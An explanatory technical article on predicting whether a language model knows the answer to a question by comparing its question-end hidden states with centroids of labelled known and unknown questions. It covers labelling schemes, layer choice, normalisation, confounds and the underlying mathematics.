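# Using hidden-state clusters to estimate whether a language model knows an answer

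## What it means for a language model to know an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a factual question, it will nearly always continue with something that looks like an answer, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of knowledge in the numbers a model computes internally while it processes the question. One simple method compares these numbers for a new question with those for a few questions already tested on the model. If they are closer to the numbers for questions the model can answer than to those for questions it can't, the method predicts that the model can answer the new question too.

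In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model with published weights, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo", which the grader accepted as correct, and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". In the everyday sense, the model does not know who makes the bus. Finding that out took 1,000 sampled answers and a grader that already had the correct one, whereas a hidden-state estimate is meant to reach the same conclusion from the question alone.

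### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model can process a question, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, receives "Napoleon" as three tokens (N, ap, oleon), to take an example from Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer does this to the vector at each position:

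h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

Here ℓ is the layer and i is the token's position. The term a is the output of an attention step, which brings in information from the token itself and those before it, and m is the output of a small network that works on that position alone. h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for token i. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) closely examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. A twelve-token question therefore produces 336 hidden states in this model. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 of them), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

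Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. That hidden state, taken before the model generates anything, is called the question-end state. Each layer has one, and some layers work better than others. In chat models, the last token is usually not the question mark, because the software adds formatting markers around the question, and the final ones open the assistant's turn. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, treat the choice of position among these closing tokens as another setting to tune.

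Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats this as the main phase in which a model acquires facts. Fine-tuning is further training on smaller, chosen material, for instance to turn a model that continues text into an assistant, and it can also add facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) took 800 medical terms, each with an official code (ataxia is HP:0001251). Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms at the start and 71.9% after twenty rounds of fine-tuning. Changing the weights also changes the hidden states, so a record of what a model knew before fine-tuning may be inaccurate afterwards.

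### Knowing as reliable answering

Language model researchers have used the word "knowledge" rather loosely. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) set out five definitions from philosophy and found that most experiments use a weaker standard than any of them, counting a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence about it. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines knowledge by this kind of test, treating one correct answer as evidence that the model has mastered the fact.

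A single answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. A model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany under one phrasing and Hamburg under another. Even with the phrasing fixed, the model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so a second attempt can differ from the first. Gemma would give the correct answer "Volvo" in only about 1 of 100 attempts, but a tester who saw only that answer would conclude that it knows the fact.

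To test whether a model knows an answer, researchers can ask it the same question repeatedly, with fixed wording and sampling settings, then grade each answer and calculate the share that are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this share as the ground truth for knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw eight answers and require more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. The working definition is that a model knows the answer to a question if it reliably answers that question correctly. Questions it gets right only some of the time count as weak, and whoever labels the questions chooses the cut-offs.

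This definition describes how a model behaves on a particular question, answered in a particular way. Answering one question correctly doesn't establish that the model knows the underlying fact. A model can correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which famous band first played there, so Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model passes four questions about it, two of them reversed. In their experiments, letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not produce directly, so a question labelled "unknown" may be one the model could answer with time to reason.

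Lucky guesses are harder to exclude. A lucky guess is not knowledge on at least two of the philosophical definitions, either because a guess is not a belief or because nothing justifies it. Repeated sampling filters out most random guesses. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) avoids multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing, and treats guessing as negligible even where the answer must be a country. That seems right for random guesses, but less so for a model that habitually gives the same answer. A model that named the United States as the winner of every Olympic event would be reliably correct about quite a few of them.

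Whatever the cut-off, whether an answer counts as known depends on the model as well as the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) put the same factual questions to three models of similar size from different developers. On average, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the questions. For the remaining 20% or so, a label copied from one model to the other would be false. How hard a question is for people is also an unreliable guide to whether a model knows the answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues took competition mathematics problems for which they had student results, and used hidden states to predict how hard each problem was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The correlation between that prediction and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as the model did more reasoning.

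### Three different targets

Papers on what models know tend to share a vocabulary while predicting different things. The Volvo question separates them.

| Target | The question it answers | Gemma 2 9B on the Volvo B58 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the question | Will the model answer this correctly? | Almost never: "Volvo" has a probability of about 1% |
| Correctness of an answer | Is this particular answer right? | Yes if the sample reads "Volvo", no if it reads "BMW" |
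| Unexpressed knowledge | Does the model encode an answer it does not produce? | Apparently yes: "Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 samples, yet a probe ranks it first |

The evidence in the last row comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on the model's hidden states without changing the model. The probe takes the question and a candidate answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. It gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW" 0.024, ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. The researchers had to add "Volvo Buses" to the list by hand because the model never generated it. Although the ranking was perfect, using the probe to accept or reject each answer with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both correct ones.

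Comparing a question with labelled questions is meant to estimate whether the model can answer it correctly. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues distinguished this probability, which they called P(IK) for "I know", from P(True), the probability that a given answer is correct. They describe P(True) as concerning the world, since an answer's validity is an external fact even when the model wrote the answer, while P(IK) concerns the model.

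The hidden state at the end of the question is computed before the model samples an answer, so it is the same for every sample. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, a score computed from that state can at best estimate that rate. It cannot distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. A hidden state taken from the answer can differ between samples, so a score computed from it does not have this limit.

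Predictors of whether a model knows an answer are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a question the model answers correctly, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a predictor gives five questions the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the model answers the ones scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 correctly and the other two wrongly. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The 0.9 is higher than both wrong answers' scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are higher than only the 0.2, so the correct answer has the higher score in four of the six pairs. The AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it, and it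 does not show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a correct answer.

On this measure, correctness is much easier to predict after the model has answered. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tried to detect Mistral-7b-instruct's wrong answers to trivia questions. A probe at the end of the question reached 0.76, and one on the words that carry the answer (such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) reached 0.85. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, fine-tuned a small model so that its hidden states would predict correctness at the end of the question and at the end of the answer. On medical exam questions, the scores were 0.63 and 0.83 respectively. A score of 0.83 for checking finished answers is therefore little evidence of how well one can predict correctness beforehand.

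Findings on unexpressed knowledge need even more care, because they can suggest that a model knows an answer it never gives. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 can reproduce 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark when given the original surrounding text, yet fail to recall 25–33% when asked without reasoning. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looks for such facts by supplying only the first token of the answer and letting the model finish it. This work reveals what models store, but a user who asks Gemma about the bus will still read "BMW". An estimate that marked the question as known because of an answer the model never gives would not serve its purpose.

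### Why estimate beforehand, and how

The main reason to estimate early whether a model knows an answer is to save time and money. In experiments by Alkiek and colleagues, a small model took about 10 seconds to answer a medical question directly and 81 seconds if it reasoned first, so knowing which questions need reasoning can save time. Lugoloobi and colleagues used predictions from hidden states at the end of the question to choose among several models, and matched the best single model on a mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. Gottesman and Geva list other uses: fetching documents when the model lacks a fact, declining to answer, or finding gaps in knowledge that further training might fill.

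An early prediction does not always save computation. When Alkiek and colleagues tuned their system for a single device, the tuned system did not use the early prediction, because generating a quick answer and then checking it took little enough computation. On a server with four model sizes to choose from, removing the early prediction lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 6.3 points at similar speed.

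What the estimate stands in for is the measured success rate. Anyone can measure that rate directly on a question whose answer they already have. For a fresh question there may be nothing to grade against, and this, as much as the expense of sampling, is why a proxy is useful. The proxy does require access to the hidden states, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT-5. The procedure has five steps:

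1. **Label.** Put a few questions with established answers to the model repeatedly, and mark each as known or unknown by how often the model is right. These questions are the reference set.
2. **Extract.** Run each question through the model once and save its question-end state at a chosen layer.
3. **Compare.** Do the same for the new question, and see which group it lies closer to. The simplest way is to measure the distance to each group's average, or centroid.
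4. **Validate.** Try the estimate on further questions where the model's success rate has been measured.
5. **Use.** Let the model answer, look the matter up, abstain, or set the question aside for training.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used nearly the same method as the sketch, but with one graded answer per question and tens of thousands of labelled trivia questions instead of a few. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the question separately for questions the model got right and wrong, then scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.83 on unseen trivia. Using the same line on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, gave an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. Only the validation step would have revealed this failure.

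## Building the reference set: labels and hidden states

Each question in a reference set has a label recording how reliably the model answers it and a vector, a hidden state the model computes while processing the question. Mistakes in either affect every later estimate. A wrong label puts a question in the wrong group, and a poor choice of questions or vectors can make the "known" and "unknown" groups differ in something other than knowledge, such as question length.

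### Asking and grading

The questions need short, established answers that don't vary with the date or the source. In *KA2L*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the average salary of a working American, with $59,039 as the accepted answer. The model gave a different figure in each of ten attempts, and most of the figures were plausible. A question like this will be labelled unknown regardless of what the model has learned about American pay.

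The tester then asks the model each question several times. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, has to be above zero, or the answers will be nearly identical. Grading the answers by computer takes some care because a correct answer can have many forms. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts about Arab culture. Its grader evens out differences in spelling, then checks whether the model's answer contains an accepted answer. In a pilot with 200 questions, the number counted as known in English rose from 6 to 30 after the researchers added aliases (other names for the same thing), many from Wikipedia's redirects and links between languages.

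String matching can also mark wrong answers as correct. Aijaz and colleagues therefore never count a hedged answer as correct. They also exclude any accepted answer that appears in the question, since a model could just repeat it. If the question asks who produces the Volvo B58, the second rule would exclude "Volvo" and leave only "Volvo Buses".

To check the grader, the researchers had another language model judge 1,080 answers from each of four models by meaning. After weighting the sample to match the whole collection, they estimated the grader's error rate at 4.6% to 13.4%, depending on the model. Most of the errors were answers that the judge accepted and the grader had rejected. The models answer few of these questions correctly, so wrongly rejecting even a few percent of answers excludes a large share of the correct ones. Judges can also introduce errors. The researchers had to switch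 off one judge's reasoning because it kept repeating the words "correct" and "incorrect" before reaching a verdict, which interfered with the software that read the verdict.

When a correct answer is wrongly rejected, a question the model can answer goes into the unknown group. If a fraction *e* of that group is mislabelled this way, its centroid moves, on average, a fraction *e* of the way towards the known centroid. One mistake in a group of five moves it a fifth of the way on average, so a small reference set is worth grading by hand.

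### Turning grades into labels

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a labelling scheme called SliCK to find out which facts were new to a model before fine-tuning. It uses ten prompts per question, each with four other questions and their answers as examples. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and sixteen answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

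*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the scheme to about 169,000 questions with Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The last column gives the share of questions in each category.

| SliCK category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share for Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 20% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 22% |
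| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 15% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 42% |

The four categories are still in use. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sets aside a group of HighlyKnown facts and measures how many of them a model loses when it learns new ones.

Aijaz and colleagues use a variant that takes less compute, with eight sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and a plain instruction to answer concisely. They count an answer as valid if the model finished it or produced some answer text, and they drop any question with fewer than half of its answers valid. This rule mostly affects models that reason first, which can run out of tokens before they answer. The researchers label a question known if at least 75% of the valid answers are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. With eight valid answers, a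 question is known if six to eight are correct, weak if two to five are, and unknown if none or one is.

The two schemes can label the same question differently. Suppose the correct answer is always the most probable one but comes up in only half of the model's samples. All ten greedy answers are correct, so SliCK labels the question HighlyKnown. The eight-sample scheme would label it weak 82% of the time and known 14% of the time. The labels can also differ when the model almost never answers correctly. If a model is right in one sample out of a hundred, about as often as Gemma names Volvo, there is an 80% chance that at least one of SliCK's 160 samples is correct, which would make the question WeaklyKnown. The eight-sample scheme will almost certainly label it unknown.

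The eight-sample scheme takes less compute, and it also suits a reference set because each label describes the model's behaviour on a single prompt, which can also supply the hidden state. A SliCK label pools ten prompts, each with its own question-end state, and the model may do better on some of them than on others.

### How noisy the labels are

Eight answers give only a rough idea of the success rate. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a question gets the label "known" is

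P(known) = Σ C(8, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6, 7 and 8

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight answers are correct. For p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.296, 0.198 and 0.058, which add up to 0.55. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| True success rate | Labelled unknown | Labelled weak | Labelled known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
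| 0.3 | 26% | 73% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 4% | 96% |

A question with a success rate of 0.7 is below the 75% threshold and should be labelled weak, but it is labelled known slightly more than half the time. Two people labelling it independently would agree about half the time. Sampling more answers reduces the error slowly, and even with 100 answers the question would still pass the threshold about 16% of the time.

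Labels can change even when the model's answers aren't randomly sampled. Li and colleagues labelled the same unmodified Qwen2-7B twice. About 91% of the HighlyKnown questions kept their label, compared with 78% of the MaybeKnown questions and 95% of those in the two lowest categories, which were merged. No question moved between the top and bottom groups. These three groups depend only on greedy answers, so the changes must come almost entirely from the random choice of prompt examples. Aijaz and colleagues also found that the middle label was the least stable when they sampled new answers.

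The obvious remedy is to leave out questions with intermediate success rates. For their probes, Aijaz and colleagues compared known questions only with those the model had got wrong all eight times. Requiring eight correct answers for the known group would be stricter, although a question with a success rate of 0.69 would still pass about one time in twenty. But the method is then tested only on the extremes, which are easier to tell apart, so its score will be too optimistic for a collection that also includes the questions in between.

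### Labels without accepted answers

Sometimes nobody has a list of accepted answers. One can still measure how much the model's answers differ from each other, on the assumption that a model which knows the answer will keep giving it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that compares meanings instead of words. They sample ten answers and sort them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a separate language model decides, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If cluster k contains nₖ of the N answers, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

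H = − Σₖ (nₖ / N) · ln(nₖ / N)

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. For ten answers, it reaches its maximum of about 2.3 when they all differ in meaning. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked which country the Häagen-Dazs ice cream brand came from. Four answers were Poland, two were the United States (the correct answer), two were variants of "Scandinavia", one was Belgium, and one was Jamaica. The entropy of these answers is about 1.47.

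Turning entropy into a label requires a cut-off. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) choose the one that splits the questions into a low and a high group with as little spread as possible around each group's average. The cut-off therefore depends on the collection, and adding many hard questions could change the labels of existing ones. Yin and colleagues instead minimise the squared difference between each entropy and its label, where known is 0 and unknown is 1. This always puts the cut-off at about 0.5, although they call it dynamic, because any entropy below 0.5 is closer to 0 and any above it is closer to 1. With ten answers, this rule is very strict. Nine answers in one cluster and one in another give an entropy of 0.33, which counts as known, but a split of eight and two gives 0.5004, which is just high enough to count as unknown.

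The main weakness of these labels is that a model can be consistently wrong. Gemma named BMW as the maker of the Volvo bus in about three quarters of its attempts. If it had done so every time, the entropy would have been zero and the question would have entered the reference set as known. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with such errors, which a model might pick up from common misconceptions in its training data. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That is good for a method that needs no accepted answers, but far from accurate enough to replace grading.

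The clustering step can also make a model appear uncertain when all its answers are correct. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the clustering step treated these as different answers.

Entropy labels may be worth using even when accepted answers exist. Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained on them generalized better to new sets of questions than probes trained on correctness labels. They suggest that entropy should be easier to find in the hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts. That may be right, but entropy labels give an estimate of whether the model will answer consistently, which is only a proxy for whether it will answer correctly. A compromise is to look up the answers to only the low-entropy questions and remove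 those the model consistently gets wrong.

### Which token to use

The default choice is the question-end state. This state depends on the whole prompt, so an extra instruction or a different example will change the vector even if the question stays the same. New questions should therefore use exactly the same format as the reference set. The wording of the questions will still vary in practice, and the effect of this is worth checking. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Parameters to Answers*, which studies how models retrieve a country's continent. They worked out directions in the hidden states from one wording ("Which continent is Kenya located in?") and tested them on two others.

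Another option is to read the hidden state at the name of the person or thing the question is about. Gottesman and Geva do this with a name such as "Napoleon" to estimate how accurately the model will answer questions about Napoleon in general. One vector covers many questions, which makes this method useful for finding gaps in a model's knowledge but unable to distinguish an easy question about Napoleon from an obscure one.

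*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) averages the hidden states over all the tokens of a text. The average doesn't depend on a single formatting marker, but it weights all tokens equally, including early ones whose hidden states cannot reflect the text that follows. In a short question, half the tokens may come before the word that makes the question hard.

With models that reason before answering, one can also use the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. This state reflects facts that the model has recalled along the way, but by then most of the computation is done. Using a state from partway through is less promising. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens reached only 32% accuracy, doing slightly better than chance towards the end. A probe that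 combined information from many tokens reached 88%. These probes predicted the model's choice, not whether it was correct, but the result suggests that one token from the middle of a long piece of reasoning is a poor summary of it. CLUE avoids relying on a single position by using the difference between the hidden states at the start and the end of the reasoning.

### Which layer to use

The earliest layers are of little use. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truth on seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, using 100,000 labelled examples. At the first layer, the probes did little better than chance. The error was lowest 64% to 80% of the way through the model and rose after that. Using the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest model, but by only 0.018 in the largest.

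Other studies got the best results at different layers. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether Qwen3-4B would write a working program, and got the best results at layer 30 of 36.

| Study | What the labels record | Model | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aijaz and colleagues | Known, or wrong all eight times | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
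| | | Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| | | Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 65% |
| *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Truth | Qwen2.5, seven sizes | 16 of 24 to 64 of 80 | 64–80% |
| Di Cicco | Whether the code passes its tests | Qwen3-4B | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Yin and colleagues | Low or high semantic entropy | Llama-3.1-8B | 31 or 32 of 32 | 97–100% |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 to 28 of 28 | 68–100% |

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B are far apart, even though both concern factual questions. One likely reason is that the labels measure different things, entropy and correctness. Entropy describes how varied the model's output is, and the last layers determine the probabilities of the next token. Correctness is not tied to the output in this way. Di Cicco suggests that the final layers lose some general information about the prompt as they specialise in predicting the next token, which would explain an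 earlier peak. The classifiers also differ. Aijaz and colleagues used a linear one, while Yin and colleagues trained a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a linear classifier misses.

The location of a peak is also less informative than it seems, because when layers score about the same, small differences in sampling decide which one comes first. Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36, and their average validation scores ranged from 0.873 to 0.878. In 50 repetitions with different splits of the data, the selection procedure chose layer 30 sixteen times and layer 29, the lowest available, thirteen times, so the true peak may well be below layer 29. Aijaz and colleagues likewise describe a broad plateau from the middle of the network onwards.

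Choosing the layer that scores best on the test questions makes its score too high, because that layer did best partly by chance. Yin and colleagues chose their layer this way. Di Cicco chose a layer using only the training data and used the test questions once, at the end. A reference set of twenty questions is too small for Di Cicco's method, and trying 32 layers on it would almost guarantee that some layer separates the groups by chance. It is safer to decide in advance on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, or to choose one using a larger labelled set from the same model.

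The groups can separate well at a layer other than the one where the model settles on an answer. Wei and colleagues found that in Qwen-2.5-3B, the part of the hidden state that identifies the country grows stronger in layers where altering it does not yet affect the continent information in later layers. Prediction only requires the information to be present at a layer, even if the model does not use it there.

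Software usually counts the input vectors as layer 0, so a model with 32 layers returns 33 vectors per token, and "layer 16" can refer to two different vectors. Many programs also rescale the final vector before returning it, so it isn't comparable with the others. Wei and colleagues record every vector before that rescaling.

### Centring and scaling

Hidden states from the same model tend to have a lot in common whatever the question, and this shared part can hide the differences that matter. For example, the made-up two-number hidden states (100, 1) and (100, −1) look almost identical because the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, is 0.9998. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

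Centring means subtracting an average *m* from every vector in this way. Length normalisation then divides each vector by its own length, so that only the direction counts:

z = (h − m) / ‖h − m‖

Centring comes before normalising because the reverse order, though it would still remove the shared part, would generally leave vectors of different lengths. Centring alone doesn't affect straight-line distances, since it moves all the points together, but it changes cosines a great deal. The average *m* should give the known and unknown groups equal weight. Otherwise it lies closer to the larger group, and the directions depend on how many questions of each kind are in the set.

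Di Cicco and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* both use standardisation instead. For each position in the vector, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that a few positions with very large values don't dominate the distance. Both then compress the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which they vary most. A handful of questions is not enough to estimate thousands of standard deviations, but none of these steps needs labels, so any large pool of similar questions will do, as long as it excludes the test questions. The averages and scales computed from that pool must then stay fixed for every new question.

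### Removing the effect of prompt length

Long prompts often contain harder problems, and a hidden state can reflect prompt length, so a method that appears to detect knowledge could be detecting only length. On Di Cicco's 444 programming tasks, the number of tokens alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657.

Di Cicco removed this effect by regression. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, he fitted a straight line to its values across the training prompts, with the prompt's token count *n* as the only input, and kept what the line did not explain:

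hⱼ′ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ · n)

Here hⱼ is the j-th number in the hidden state, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the intercept and slope of its line. Test prompts use the same intercepts and slopes. The AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of the signal did not depend linearly on length.

This kind of regression removes only linear effects of length. It can also remove too much, because if long tasks really are harder for the model, some of what it removes was useful for predicting failure. The corrected score is best read as the part of the performance that length can't account for, not as a better predictor.

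Length matters less for short factual questions. Aijaz and colleagues found that it predicted whether the model knew the answer with an AUROC of at most 0.58. When they matched the known and unknown groups on length, the probe's AUROC for Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.890 to 0.831. They also ran a control probe at layer 0, which scored about 0.5. That score was almost guaranteed, because every prompt ends with the same formatting marker and the question-end vectors at layer 0 are therefore all alike.

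### Matching the known and unknown groups

Length is only one of the ways in which the groups can differ. Suppose that a hidden state is roughly the sum of a part for the topic and a part for whether the model knows the answer, and that there are two topics, geography and music. The difference between the centroids is then

c(known) − c(unknown) = d + (s₁ − s₂) · t

where *d* is the difference due to knowledge, *t* is the difference between the average geography question and the average music question, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of geography questions in the known and unknown groups. If geography makes up 80% of the known group and 30% of the unknown group, half of the full difference between the topics ends up in the comparison. A new question about a river would look known partly because it is about geography. If both groups contain the same share, the second term disappears.

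Imbalances like this arise easily because models know some kinds of fact much better than others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues built their questions from fixed templates, one for each type of fact, and the share of known questions differed sharply between templates. Random selection would therefore give the known and unknown groups different mixes of templates. Aijaz and colleagues faced a similar problem with language, since the models knew more of the facts in English than in Arabic. They trained their probes on 1,250 known and 1,250 unknown questions in each language so that language alone could not separate the groups.

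The simplest way to build a small reference set is to pair each known question with an unknown one from the same template, on the same topic and with a similar number of tokens. For example, "who wrote" a famous novel can be paired with "who wrote" an obscure one. Many questions will have no match, so you will need to label more than the final set will contain. Different wordings of the same question should all go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the method will be tested on questions it has in effect already seen.

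Matching can make the estimate look worse on the original collection. If a model knows most capitals and few album tracks, the topic helps predict whether it will answer correctly, and a matched reference set removes that information. But matching also makes the comparison depend less on the collection's mix of topics, which may be quite different in another collection.

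## Scoring a new question by its distance to the labelled groups

Once each reference question has a label and a vector, scoring a new question takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let k be the average vector of the known questions and u the average vector of the unknown ones. These are the two centroids. If h is the new question's hidden state, taken from the same layer and centred and scaled in the same way, its score is

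s(h) = ‖h − u‖² − ‖h − k‖²

The score is the new question's squared distance to the unknown centroid minus its squared distance to the known centroid. A positive score means the question is closer to the known centroid, so the nearest-centroid rule labels it known.

This example uses two coordinates, though real hidden states have thousands. Suppose the known questions are at (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 0), and the unknown ones are at (0, 3), (1, 5) and (−1, 4). The centroids are (3, 1) and (0, 4). A new question at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4 + 4 = 8 to the unknown centroid and 1 + 1 = 2 to the known one. Its score is 8 − 2 = 6, so the rule labels it known.

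### Why the boundary is straight

Multiplying out the two squares gives a ‖h‖² in each, and these cancel:

s(h) = 2(k − u) · h + ‖u‖² − ‖k‖²

The score is therefore a linear function of the hidden state, with a fixed weight for each coordinate plus a constant. In the example it is 6x − 6y + 6. The boundary between the two verdicts is the line y = x + 1, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the centroids.

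A question's score depends only on its position along the direction from one centroid to the other. A question at (100, 100), far from every reference, therefore scores 6, the same as the question at (2, 2). Using plain distances instead of squared ones would leave every verdict the same but change how strong the verdicts look. The difference would be 1.41 for the question at (2, 2) and only 0.02 for the one at (100, 100).

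### When the rule is the best possible

Suppose that the known questions follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around k, that the unknown ones follow another around u, and that both have the same variance σ² in every direction. The probability density of a known question at h is then proportional to exp(−‖h − k‖² / 2σ²), and likewise for unknown questions with u. Dividing one density by the other and taking the logarithm gives s(h) / 2σ². If b is the base rate, the share of questions in the collection that the model knows, Bayes' rule adds one more term:

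ln [P(known | h) / P(unknown | h)] = s(h) / 2σ² + ln [b / (1 − b)]

When the two groups are equally common, the last term is zero and the closer centroid's label is always the more probable one. No other rule would make fewer errors on average than choosing that label.

In the example, the estimated variance within the groups is 1, so a score of 6 means log-odds of 3, or a 95% chance that the model knows the answer. This assumes that the model knows half the questions in the collection. If it knew only 10% of them, the same score would mean a 69% chance, and if it knew 2%, a 29% chance. A balanced reference set puts the cut-off at zero, which is therefore wrong for most real collections. Moving the cut-off corrects this, and the centroids can stay where they are.

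Under the same model, if the centroids are δ standard deviations apart, the rule is right with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2). In the example, δ is 4.2 and the rule would be right 98% of the time. With δ = 1, it would be right 69% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.76. Orgad and colleagues got the same AUROC from a trained probe applied at the end of trivia questions, so the two groups probably overlap a great deal in practice.

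The assumption of equal spread may also be wrong. *Silence the Judge* (2026) describes a way to reward a model during training by clustering its finished solutions without labels. In an analysis of 1,000 solutions from the GSM8K arithmetic set, the final hidden states of 913 correct solutions averaged a distance of 0.249 from the centroid, compared with 1.029 for 34 incorrect ones. If wrong answers are more scattered, the best boundary curves around the correct group, and a straight one halfway between the centroids will accept too many wrong answers. But both figures appear to be distances from a single centre, which would lie close to the correct solutions because there are so many more of them. Wrong solutions would then be farther from it even if they formed a tight cluster of their own.

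### How a difference in topic misleads the rule

Adding a third coordinate for topic, with 0 for geography and 6 for music, changes the new question's label in the example. All the known references happen to be about geography and all the unknown ones about music, so the centroids become (3, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 6). The new question is about music, so it is now at (2, 2, 6). Its squared distance is 8 to the unknown centroid and 1 + 1 + 36 = 38 to the known one. The score falls from 6 to −30, and the rule labels the question unknown because of its topic.

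The opposite error also occurs. A geography question at (0, 4, 0) differs from the average unknown question only in topic, yet it scores 18 and counts as known. Matching the groups on topic would prevent both errors.

### Adjusting for variation within the groups

When exact matching is impossible, a different distance can help. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which questions with the same label already vary a lot:

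D²(h, k) = (h − k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − k)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Replacing the ordinary distance with this one gives linear discriminant analysis. The score is still linear in h, but its direction is Σ⁻¹(k − u) instead of k − u. This rule is the best possible one when the two groups are Gaussian, equally common and share a covariance of any shape.

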